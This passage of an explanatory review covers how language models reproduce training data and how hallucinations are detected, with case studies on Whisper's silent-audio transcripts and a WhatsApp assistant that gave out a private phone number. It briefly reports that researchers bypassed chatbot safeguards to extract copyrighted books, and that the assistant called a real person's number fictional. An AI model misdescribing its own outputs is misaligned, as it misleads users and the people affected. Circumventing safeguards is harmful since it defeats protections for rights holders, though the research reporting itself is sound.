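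A low memorization score can mean that the test didn't suit the model. Prefix continuation works for base models, which continue a text, but chatbots tend to reply to a passage instead. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo at first appeared to have memorized almost nothing. But Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models* that other prompts did extract training text from early versions of ChatGPT.

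Exact matching also works badly for long texts, where one changed word would make a whole chapter count as a failure. Ahmed and colleagues use a more tolerant measure:

near-verbatim recall = (words of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages) / (words in the book)

Their program finds runs of identical words in the book and the output. It joins runs with no more than two differing words between them and discards any passage with fewer than 20 matching words. It then repeats the process, allowing gaps of up to ten words but requiring at least 100 matching words. Suppose a model reproduces 70 words of a 1,000-word story, changes one word, reproduces the next 50, and later reproduces another 15. The program joins the first two runs into a passage with 120 matching words and discards the third, so recall is 120/1,000, or 12 percent.

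### Three open models and five kinds of prompt

Barmina and colleagues measured capability and propensity on the same three models and searched for every output in the complete training data. The first model, Comma, has 7 billion weights and was trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. The second, DFM Decoder, is Comma with further training, two-thirds of it on a Danish corpus called Dynaword and one-third on Common Pile. The third is the 32-billion-weight base version of OLMo 3, whose corpus, Dolma 3, has about 6 trillion tokens. There are four pairs of model and corpus because DFM Decoder has two corpora.

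Each model received five kinds of input:

- no prompt, only the marker that begins a document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence from a collection written by volunteers
- a sentence that resembles the training data but comes from a source the model has not seen
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

The researchers removed any sentence that occurred whole in the corpus, so that an ordinary prompt would not accidentally act as a prefix. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences, 826 occurred in Dolma 3. The researchers then collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each combination of input type and pair, or 200,000 in total.

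There was no single book to compare an output with, so this version of near-verbatim recall divides by the number of words in the *output*. It also uses lower minimum lengths for short outputs and averages over all the matching documents the search retrieved. Its values are therefore not comparable with the share of a book that a model reproduces.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Training prefix |
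|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.0353 | 0.0338 | 0.0023 | 0.0034 | 0.0291 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.0072 | 0.0286 | 0.0061 | 0.0029 | 0.0260 |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.0475 | 0.0273 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 | 0.0460 |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.0249 | 0.0121 | 0.0021 | 0.0012 | 0.0085 |

Training prefixes led to much more copying than either kind of sentence, with recall 4 to 57 times higher. With no prompt, however, the models copied at least as much as with prefixes in three of the four pairs, though only OLMo 3 showed a difference too large to put down to chance. In the fourth pair, DFM Decoder on Common Pile, the model rarely reproduced English text because it mostly writes Danish without a prompt. Prompting it with one English word brought its recall back to about the level reached with prefixes.

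The pattern also held when Barmina and colleagues counted only outputs that contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the corpus, leaving out runs that merely repeated a phrase. The share of such outputs was 0.4 to 0.9 percent for everyday sentences, 1.4 to 2.8 percent for similar sentences and 9.0 to 13.6 percent for prefixes. Without a prompt, it ranged from 1.9 percent for DFM Decoder on Common Pile to 41.4 percent for OLMo 3.

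Most of what the models copied without a prompt was boilerplate. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs per model and setting, mainly the longest matches. Comma's matches were largely software licences, code and templated pages, and 72 of OLMo 3's matches were coding exercises or other code. In Danish, DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of sales and auctions from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Everyday sentences sometimes led into passages from the Bible.

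Some of the copied text was rare, unlike boilerplate, which tends to appear many times in a corpus. Without a prompt, 6.6 percent of Comma's outputs contained a long run that occurs exactly once in the corpus. With a prefix, 5.1 percent did.

### The propensity score

To compare the two kinds of measurement, Barmina and colleagues combine them in one score:

propensity score = p / (p + c)

Here p is the amount of copying with an ordinary input and c is the amount with a training prefix. A score of 0.5 means the model copied equally in both cases, and a score of 0 means it copied nothing with the ordinary input. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the rounded values are p = 0.025 and c = 0.009, so the score is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.009), or about 0.74. OLMo 3 copied nearly three times as much with no prompt as when the researchers tried to extract text with a training prefix. For everyday and similar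 sentences, scores ranged from 0.017 to 0.201 across all four pairs.

The propensity score is relative, so it doesn't show how much a model copies. A model that copies almost nothing in either setting could have the same score as one that copies constantly in both. The score also depends on which documents supply the prefixes. Barmina and colleagues chose documents at random, and a tester who picked heavily duplicated ones would probably get more copying and a lower score.

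Given a prefix from a document, the models produced the document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs, but 9.0 to 13.6 percent of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus. Most of the long copies therefore came from other documents, and the usual test, which looks only for the correct continuation, would have missed them. If a model were given the opening of one person's biography and continued with text from another's, that test would not count the output as memorized, and a fact-checker would treat it as an invention.

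All three are base models, and further training as a chatbot could make them copy more or less. The inputs were also not real requests, and none mentioned a document's subject, title or author without quoting it. A request for references on a topic is that kind of prompt, and it may well lead to more copying than an everyday sentence does.

### Everyday requests to chatbots

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all released in 2024, on 3,696 ordinary prompts. The prompts covered 15 writing tasks, such as a tutorial on changing a tyre or a satire about bad coffee. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched a proxy corpus of 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They measured the *overlap rate*, the share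 of an output's characters that belong to a run of at least 50 characters found in the proxy corpus, and allowed for text that the model could have copied from the prompt.

The average overlap rate was between about 7 percent for Gemini and just over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Records of real conversations, with older models, gave similar rates. The task made a large difference:

| Task | Overlap with web text |
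|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Over 27 percent on average |
| Fictional travel blog posts | Over 5 percent in half of the outputs |
| Stories from online writing prompts | None in half of the outputs |

Explanatory writing as a whole had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing. This roughly fits the idea that models rely more on stored wording when they have to state facts, but explanations also have more stock phrases than stories do.

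Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended, to separate memory from stock phrases. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memory of the coverage evidently explains some of that overlap, but about half of it would probably have occurred anyway. The models may have taken some of that half from articles about other events.

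A run of 50 characters is about a third as long as 50 tokens, and many of the matches were ordinary phrases, such as Llama's "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive, like a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages. Only about 2.5 percent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus produced one of the longest, 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. For six of nine models, the longest copy contained code.

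*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* used a stricter minimum, counting only runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data. According to Barmina and colleagues, it prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and 0.16 to 1.4 percent of the generated tokens belonged to such runs. Much of the difference from Aerni's 7 to 15 percent is probably due to the minimum length, although the models and prompts also differed.

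Aerni and colleagues applied the same measure to human writing posted online after the models' training data ended. They compared short stories, explanations for beginners and film reviews. The models repeated short passages more regularly than people did, but the most extreme copying was by people. In all three groups, the median human text had no overlap, while the median for some of the models was as high as 7.5 percent. The average for human film reviews was over 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

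### Memorized books

The largest known reproductions are of whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models had trained on. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model given the first half of the window would produce exactly the second half. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

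Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but there were exceptions. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorized about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel by this measure. With a minimum probability of 50 percent, the share was still 43 percent. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the share was below 0.4 percent at every minimum probability reported. Averages hide such differences. The same model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

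The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue, adding only chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter novel, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

As a check, they ran the same test on Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned these from other sources, so the result supports the method.

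Memorized text can also be practically impossible to obtain. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 gave to text from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a newer novel by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They counted 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized because the model gave that text a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in the newer novel. But only 12.3 percent of the book was text that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. Obtaining the least probable text they counted as memorized would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand requests a second.

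Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall of the book (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books produced 10 percent or less of the text, although Claude reproduced four books almost completely, two of them out of copyright. The figures measure what the models can reproduce, and they are little guide to how often an ordinary user would receive pages of a novel.

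Estimates for books also depend on how short a match researchers accept. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. According to Cooper, it counted every run of five or more words that matched the book, pooled over 100 outputs for each passage. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, so a model could match a short phrase by rearranging words from the summary. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the study reported that the model had memorized 20 to 51 percent of the book, even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce.

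Cooper is a party to this dispute, since he co-wrote several of the studies that use longer minimums. He accepts that the longest matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which run to hundreds of words, are real extractions. But his objection to the headline figure is convincing, because he found no comparison with books published after the models' training.

### From copied text to false text

These studies count copied text whether or not it is true, so a correct software licence and an accurately reproduced page of Harry Potter both count. Their results can therefore put an upper limit on how many false answers are long copies, but they cannot give the actual number.

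Suppose that 10 percent of a base model's responses to everyday sentences contain a false statement. In Barmina's tests, at most 0.9 percent of responses to such sentences contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. Even if every one of those runs contained a falsehood, they would account for no more than 9 percent of the false responses to prompts like these.

The limit does not apply to short fabrications such as telephone numbers and package names, most of which are shorter than even the 50 characters in Aerni's study. A model could copy all its false telephone numbers from real web pages without affecting either result.

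Some of the text that models copied was wrong in its new context. Aerni and colleagues found that chatbots writing news articles often included real quotations word for word, but gave some of them the wrong source or no source. The researchers examined only a few of these quotations, so they could not estimate how common misattribution is.

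## Whether confidence and internal activity separate copying from inventing

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data and can't retrain the model, so researchers have looked for signs of copying in the model itself. They hope confidence is one such sign, because a model assigns a high probability to each next token of a memorized passage but should spread its probability over many guesses when it lacks a fact and invents one.

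### Perplexity and copied text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. *Fast-MIA* (2025) gives the standard formula for a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. In the test of Llama 3, if the last four words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" are one token each, and the model gives the first a probability of 20 percent and the others 90 percent each, the product is 0.146 and the perplexity is about 1.6. If a model makes up four tokens with probabilities of 50, 20, 10 and 40 percent, the product is 0.004 and the perplexity is about 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens at every step.

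Wuhrmann and colleagues tested whether text that a model generates with high confidence is copied from its training data. They gave 160 short quotations from Wikipedia articles in the Pile to the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, and collected five continuations of each. They then took every run of six consecutive tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 90 percent. Only 41 percent of these 4,701 runs occurred in the Pile.

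| Topic | Confident windows | Found in the Pile (percent) | Repeating the prompt (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67 | 8 |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38 | 32 |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36 | 29 |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25 | 15 |

Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the high figure for drugs to long drug names and the many biomedical papers in the Pile. Half of the drug windows occurred more than 50 times. Across all topics, only about a fifth of the windows matched between 1 and 49 times, few enough matches that a person could read the sources.

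The true share of matches could be higher because Pythia's tokens differ from those of the search index. But the prompts came from the Pile, so a window that merely repeated its prompt would also match. The 90 percent threshold is also less strict than it looks, because the researchers measured probabilities after sharpening them with a temperature of 0.7, which raises a token with a single rival from 83 to just over 90 percent.

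The results don't show whether confidence makes a match more likely, because they include no comparison with less confident windows. But they show that a model can predict six tokens in a row with near certainty even though the sequence may not appear in its corpus. One unmatched window came from the phrase "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", which is standard wording in cryptography. Grammar, technical vocabulary and repetition can make the next token easy to predict even when the model isn't copying.

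Confidence also doesn't show whether a false answer was copied or invented. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model knew the right answer and whether it was certain of the wrong one. They suggest that a model that is certain but lacks the knowledge may have memorized incorrect information or be confidently making something up, but their categories don't distinguish the two. In three models, between 9 and 43 percent of the errors made despite knowing the answer came with high certainty.

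### Errors that look like recall

A model's internal activity might reveal more than its output probabilities do. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Many hallucination detectors are small classifiers trained to distinguish the hidden states behind true answers from those behind false ones.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that these detectors mostly pick up whether the model is recalling something. In one example of what they call an *unassociated* hallucination, a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland. In an example of an *associated* hallucination, a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name.

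The researchers asked two models 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the attention links that carry information from the person's name to the position where the model produces the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

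In the middle and upper layers, the hidden states of associated errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated errors clustered separately. Some of this similarity comes from the selection method, since the researchers chose associated errors for their reliance on the name. But disrupting the hidden states directly, which was not part of that method, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly.

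They then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
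| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A detector trained mainly on unassociated errors could thus look excellent and still miss most associated ones. Only about 1 percent of the errors about the least-viewed people on Wikipedia were associated, compared with 29 percent for the most-viewed. Warnings that flag obscure subjects would therefore miss many associated errors, and users presumably ask about famous people more often.

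An associated error isn't necessarily a copy. The Chicago answer could come from a web page that contains the false claim, or the model could have combined Obama's name with a city from true statements about his career. Blocking attention can't distinguish these cases because it shows only that the answer depends on what the model has learned about the name, and Cheang and colleagues did not search a corpus for the claim.

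### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing exact wording would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. They sample ten answers and use a language model to test whether each pair implies one another. Answers that do so form a cluster, and the semantic entropy is

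SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of cluster c. In the simplest version, this is the cluster's share of the answers. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a model that names Canada's capital as Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.5 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If every answer means Ottawa, the entropy is zero.

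Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change with the random draw, and say it is unsuited to consistent errors learned from training data. A model that has memorized a falsehood well will repeat it, and the entropy will be as low as for a well-known truth. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example of five answers that are all wrong in the same way, with an entropy of zero.

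Models fairly often repeat the same hallucination. When Li and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each of a set of Wikipedia-based questions, about 12 percent of the hallucinations were identical all ten times. They then trained the model to vary its wording, which raised the AUROC from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. After this training, the model evidently gave different answers to some questions on which it had repeated the same error. Those errors were probably weakly held guesses, so repetition alone is poor evidence of memorization.

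Disagreement among samples doesn't rule out copying either. In the test of GPT-3.5 described earlier, "vegetative electron microscopy" was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative, so its probability was at most 69 percent. Ten samples drawn at the model's own probabilities would almost always have included at least one other phrase. Semantic entropy might have flagged "vegetative electron microscopy" as an arbitrary error, even though it is one of the clearest known examples of a copied falsehood.

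### Errors that survive rephrasing

Rewording a question is a tougher test than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. They classed the original error as prompt-dependent if any version produced the right answer, and as persistent if every version produced a confident wrong answer. They call persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary from one sample to the next.

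With ten rewordings, 62 percent of the wrong answers were prompt-dependent and 36 percent were persistent. In the remaining 2 percent, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never gave the right answer. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4 percent and the uncertain share rose to 32 percent. So most of the persistent errors were probably guesses that the model would drop when given that option. Copied falsehoods are more likely to be among the 4 percent that remained, though nobody has searched a corpus for them. More rewordings could turn some persistent errors into prompt-dependent ones, since a single correct answer changes the label.

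Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50 percent of persistent errors, compared with 36 percent of prompt-dependent ones, although results varied widely between detectors. Methods that used internal activity detected persistent errors better than prompt-dependent ones. This can be consistent with the poor results for associated errors because the two categories differ. Many persistent errors presumably arise because the model knows little about the subject, and Cheang and colleagues found errors of that kind easy to detect.

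### Guessed and recalled passages

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) started from text that the model was known to have memorized, which none of the studies above did. Working with three sizes of Pythia, they used prefix continuation to sort 64-token passages from the Pile into memorized and unmemorized, with the first half of each passage as the prompt. They then trained image-recognition networks on the model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given token.

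The most successful scheme sorted text into three categories: *guessed*, *recalled* and not memorized. In a guessed passage, the second half largely follows from the first, as in computer code that numbers the lines of a diagram. A recalled passage is memorized but lacks this predictability, such as a news story about the Germanwings crash that occurs 783 times in the Pile. The networks' F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was at least 89.0 percent for every category. For an older scheme with four categories, the lowest score was 64.7 percent. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the three-category scheme still beat every four-category alternative after a correction for this.

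Guessed passages relied more on the lower layers, where attention linked repeated elements in the two halves. Recalled passages relied on the highest layers, with each token drawing mainly on the few before it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that some parts of the network can both start a memorized passage and continue it, while others can only continue it. The start of a copied passage may therefore be the most informative place to look.

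This is the best evidence so far that copying has an internal signature, but the method would be hard to use on everyday output. The networks correctly identified 88.8 percent of recalled passages and misclassified 4.2 percent of unmemorized passages as recalled. The test categories were equal in size, but if only one passage in 100 were recalled and the rest were unmemorized, about five in six passages flagged as recalled would be unmemorized. Every test passage also came from the Pile, so the test included no invented statements. Dentan and colleagues also needed the training data to label the passages.

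### Looking for training data without the corpus

Copyright disputes have created a demand for evidence that doesn't depend on the corpus. In *Analysis of Memorization Signals in Open-Weight Language Models*, Semmar and SanJuan (2026) asked three models 50 questions about COVID-19, with answers from scientific articles that publishers may not allow software to collect. They measured how much the feed-forward part of a layer, which is often thought to store facts, changes a token's hidden state, and whether that change points in the same direction as attention's change. They then combined the two measurements.

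The combined score had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.67, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 for perplexity. With only 50 questions, much of this difference could be chance. More importantly, the score was predicting whether an answer was *correct*, and a model can answer correctly without having seen a particular article. The researchers did not know which articles the models had trained on. They also found an answer that closely followed the wording and order of a published review, but acknowledge that the answer described standard biology found in many sources.

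*Membership inference* tests more directly whether a given document was in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models tend to overfit, so training text often has lower perplexity than new text. But some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, and *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) points out that seen and unseen documents overlap heavily in a large corpus. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) nevertheless reports that a model's uncertainty can effectively distinguish files it has seen from files it has not.

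Such results depend on how researchers choose the unseen documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) warns that many tests use documents that are newer or from other sources, and so differ from the training text in style and subject. On some of these tests, simple classifiers that don't use the model at all beat the best published methods. Randomly choosing which documents go into the training set avoids this problem. Comparing the model with one trained without the document also helps, but it requires retraining, as counterfactual memorization does.

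Even a reliable membership test would work better on a novel than on a short made-up answer, which has only a few tokens. Hidden states and attention weights are available only for models whose weights are public. An outsider testing a closed chatbot can still repeat and reword the question. If the false answer keeps changing, it was probably a guess. If it stays the same even when the chatbot is allowed to decline, the model has probably learned that answer or something that strongly suggests it. The exact wording is then worth searching for in a proxy corpus.

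## Cases from deployed systems: silent audio, telephone numbers and dead links

Speech recognition offers a simple way to look for copied text. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any words in the transcript must come from the program.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model, often fails this test. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder, which works much like a language model, writes the transcript token by token. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the version called large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of silence, artificial noise and everyday sounds such as animals and machinery. They had removed files whose labels suggested speech, singing or music. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3 percent of the recordings. These are some of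 the most frequent outputs:

| Output | Share of hallucinations (percent) |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76 |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32 |
| "so" | 3.80 |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58 |
| "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" | 0.54 |
| "subtitles by the Amara.org community" | 0.46 |

The first two phrases make up about 35 percent of the hallucinations, while about a third are texts that Whisper produced only once.

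### Why the phrases point to video captions

People who post videos often end them with "thanks for watching". Volunteers subtitle videos on a site called Amara, and the credit to its community appears on screen but nobody says it aloud. Whisper is therefore very unlikely to have learned the credit from accurate transcripts of speech.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and nobody checked all of it by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stretches of silence, noise or music were paired with unrelated text. For example, a subtitle credit might appear during closing music. Training on many such pairs would teach the model to write the credit when the audio contains no speech. The output would be a misplaced copy of text that was correct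 in the original video.

Similar phrases turn up in other languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper repeatedly writes phrases such as the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching" when the audio doesn't contain them.

The sound itself seems to have little influence on the words Whisper hallucinates. Barański and colleagues shortened or lengthened 200 recordings to between 1 and 30 seconds. When Whisper hallucinated on the new versions, it repeated the text it had written for the original at most 31 percent of the time. Length mattered more, as Whisper wrote text for 52 percent of the 1-second versions, 12 percent of the 10-second versions and 62 percent of the 30-second versions.

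This is strong but indirect evidence of copying, because OpenAI has not released the training data and outsiders can't check how often these phrases accompany silence in it. The subtitle credit is the most convincing example because a model would be unlikely to guess such a long, specific phrase. Barański and colleagues scored each phrase with a separate English language model, which gave the credit a log probability of −31, compared with −9 for "thank you". Some of that gap reflects the credit's greater length.

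However, the subtitle credit makes up fewer than 1 in 200 of the hallucinations. The credit, "thanks for watching" and the other listed phrases that clearly belong to videos together make up about 13 percent. "Thank you" and "so" are common in all kinds of speech, and Whisper could produce them without having learned them from captions. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" is almost as improbable as the subtitle credit and slightly more frequent, but it has no obvious link to captions. To establish whether the hallucinations come from captions, researchers would have to train one speech model on captioned video and another on the same video with the unspoken captions removed.

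Whisper also adds text when it transcribes real conversations, which contain pauses. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of these additions harmful, for example because they described violence. Few of the harmful additions are likely to be standard video captions, so captions probably explain only part of the problem.

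### Attempts to suppress the phrases

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the decoder. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens. The researchers switched off different heads and ran the model on 8,732 short clips of city noise. The intact model wrote something for 99.97 percent of the clips. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer cut this to 24.1 percent but raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.12 to 3.57 percent. Switching off a fourth head made both figures worse.

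The researchers then kept all the heads and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The model wrote text for 15.5 percent of the noise clips, and its error rate on clear speech was 2.19 percent. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the model almost never wrote text for noise, but it also got every word of real speech wrong.

The three heads seem to influence whether Whisper writes anything at all, whatever the words are, and the results don't show that they store video captions. For more than half of the clips, the original model wrote only "so". Retraining reduced outputs longer than five tokens by 88 percent, about the same as the 84 percent reduction in all outputs.

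The 99.97 percent figure is not comparable with the 40.3 percent that Barański and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues counted any output, while Barański and colleagues ignored outputs consisting only of punctuation or symbols. When Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 recordings of room noise, it wrote something for all of them, if only a full stop, but wrote words for 61.9 percent. Researchers also differ in how they apply Whisper's filter, which can discard a transcript when the model estimates that the audio probably contains no speech.

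Several groups tried in 2026 to suppress the hallucinations by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. Aparin and colleagues first calculated the average difference between the encoder's activity on noise that led to text and on noise that did not, then shifted the activity toward the latter. This only reduced the share of noise clips for which large-v3 wrote text from 86.9 to 82.4 percent. They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a few active features from a list of 10,240. Adjusting ten features in each of two layers reduced the rate to 27.3 percent.

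Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, modified the decoder instead. They compared its hidden states for noise clips that produced text with those for clips that Whisper correctly left blank. For large-v3, they identified the four main directions in which the two groups differed and removed them from the hidden states of one layer. This raised Whisper's estimate of the probability that a clip contained no speech, so its filter rejected more clips. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of recordings, the hallucination rate fell from 31.3 to 2.4 percent. It fell to 3.7 percent when they applied the change only to clips that Whisper had already flagged as possibly silent.

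The table gives rates for each method on large-v3. The researchers used different recordings and counting rules, so the rates show each method's effect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Noise clips with text, before and after (percent) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining three attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97 to 15.5 | Errors on clear English rose from 2.12 to 2.19 percent |
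| Adjusting a few features (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9 to 27.3 | Character errors in one Chinese test rose from 9.3 to 59.9 percent |
| Removing four directions from suspect clips (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2 to 4.1 | The filter rejected 1.4 to 2.9 percent of real speech |
| Retraining on noise and spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9 to 47.8 | The average character error rate in 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398 |

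A simpler idea is to delete known phrases from the transcript. This can't remove the most frequent hallucinations, such as "thank you" and "so", because people also say them. Barański and colleagues left such phrases off their list. They tested the list, together with a program that removes repeated text, on speech with noise or other sounds added before or after it. The error rate fell from 104.8 to 17.1 percent of words. (It can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors.) Much of the improvement probably came from removing repetitions, which occurred in about 70 percent of the hallucinations they detected. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried a phrase list without removing repetitions and reduced the average rate for large-v3 only from 47.2 to 44.1 percent.

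Using a separate speech detector to remove silent stretches before Whisper transcribes the audio worked better in both studies. In the test by Barański and colleagues, one detector lowered the error rate to 8.0 percent, and adding the phrase list lowered it to 6.5 percent. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that another detector reduced hallucinations to 5.2 percent without rejecting any real speech. Detectors can also fail, and Wang and colleagues cite one that correctly classified only 61 percent of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

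Zolkepli asked whether retrained models had learned to recognize silence or just to write less. He used speech synthesizers to record thousands of the phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, then trained 33 pairs of models. All of the models trained on noise and music with empty transcripts, but only one in each pair also trained on the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the model trained on the phrases wrote text for fewer real recordings without speech, and in 32 it was better at transcribing the phrases when a voice actually said them.

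Without the spoken phrases, the quietest model wrote words for 7.1 percent of the real recordings without speech. But it recovered 29.2 percent of the phrases when a voice said them, compared with 69.8 percent for the original Whisper. The best model overall recovered 82.7 percent, though it wrote words for nearly half of the recordings without speech. Every retrained model did worse than the original across the 58 languages, even though most showed almost no change in English. Wang and colleagues tested only English speech, so their method may have drawbacks that they did not measure.

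Zolkepli also found that adjusting only the attention layers had little effect. Even with the spoken phrases in the training data, those models produced text for 76 to 91 percent of the real recordings without speech. This seems to conflict with the success of retraining three attention heads. But the training methods and test recordings differed, and nobody has tried both approaches under the same conditions.

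### Wrong telephone numbers that reach real people

A telephone number is harder to judge than a transcript of silence, because made-up digits can match somebody's real number by chance. In June 2025, a WhatsApp user in the United Kingdom asked Meta AI, the app's built-in assistant, for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the case. The assistant reportedly called the number fictional. That description is not evidence that the assistant invented the number, because a model has no record of where its digits came from and can be wrong about their origin.

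The chance that a random number belongs to somebody is

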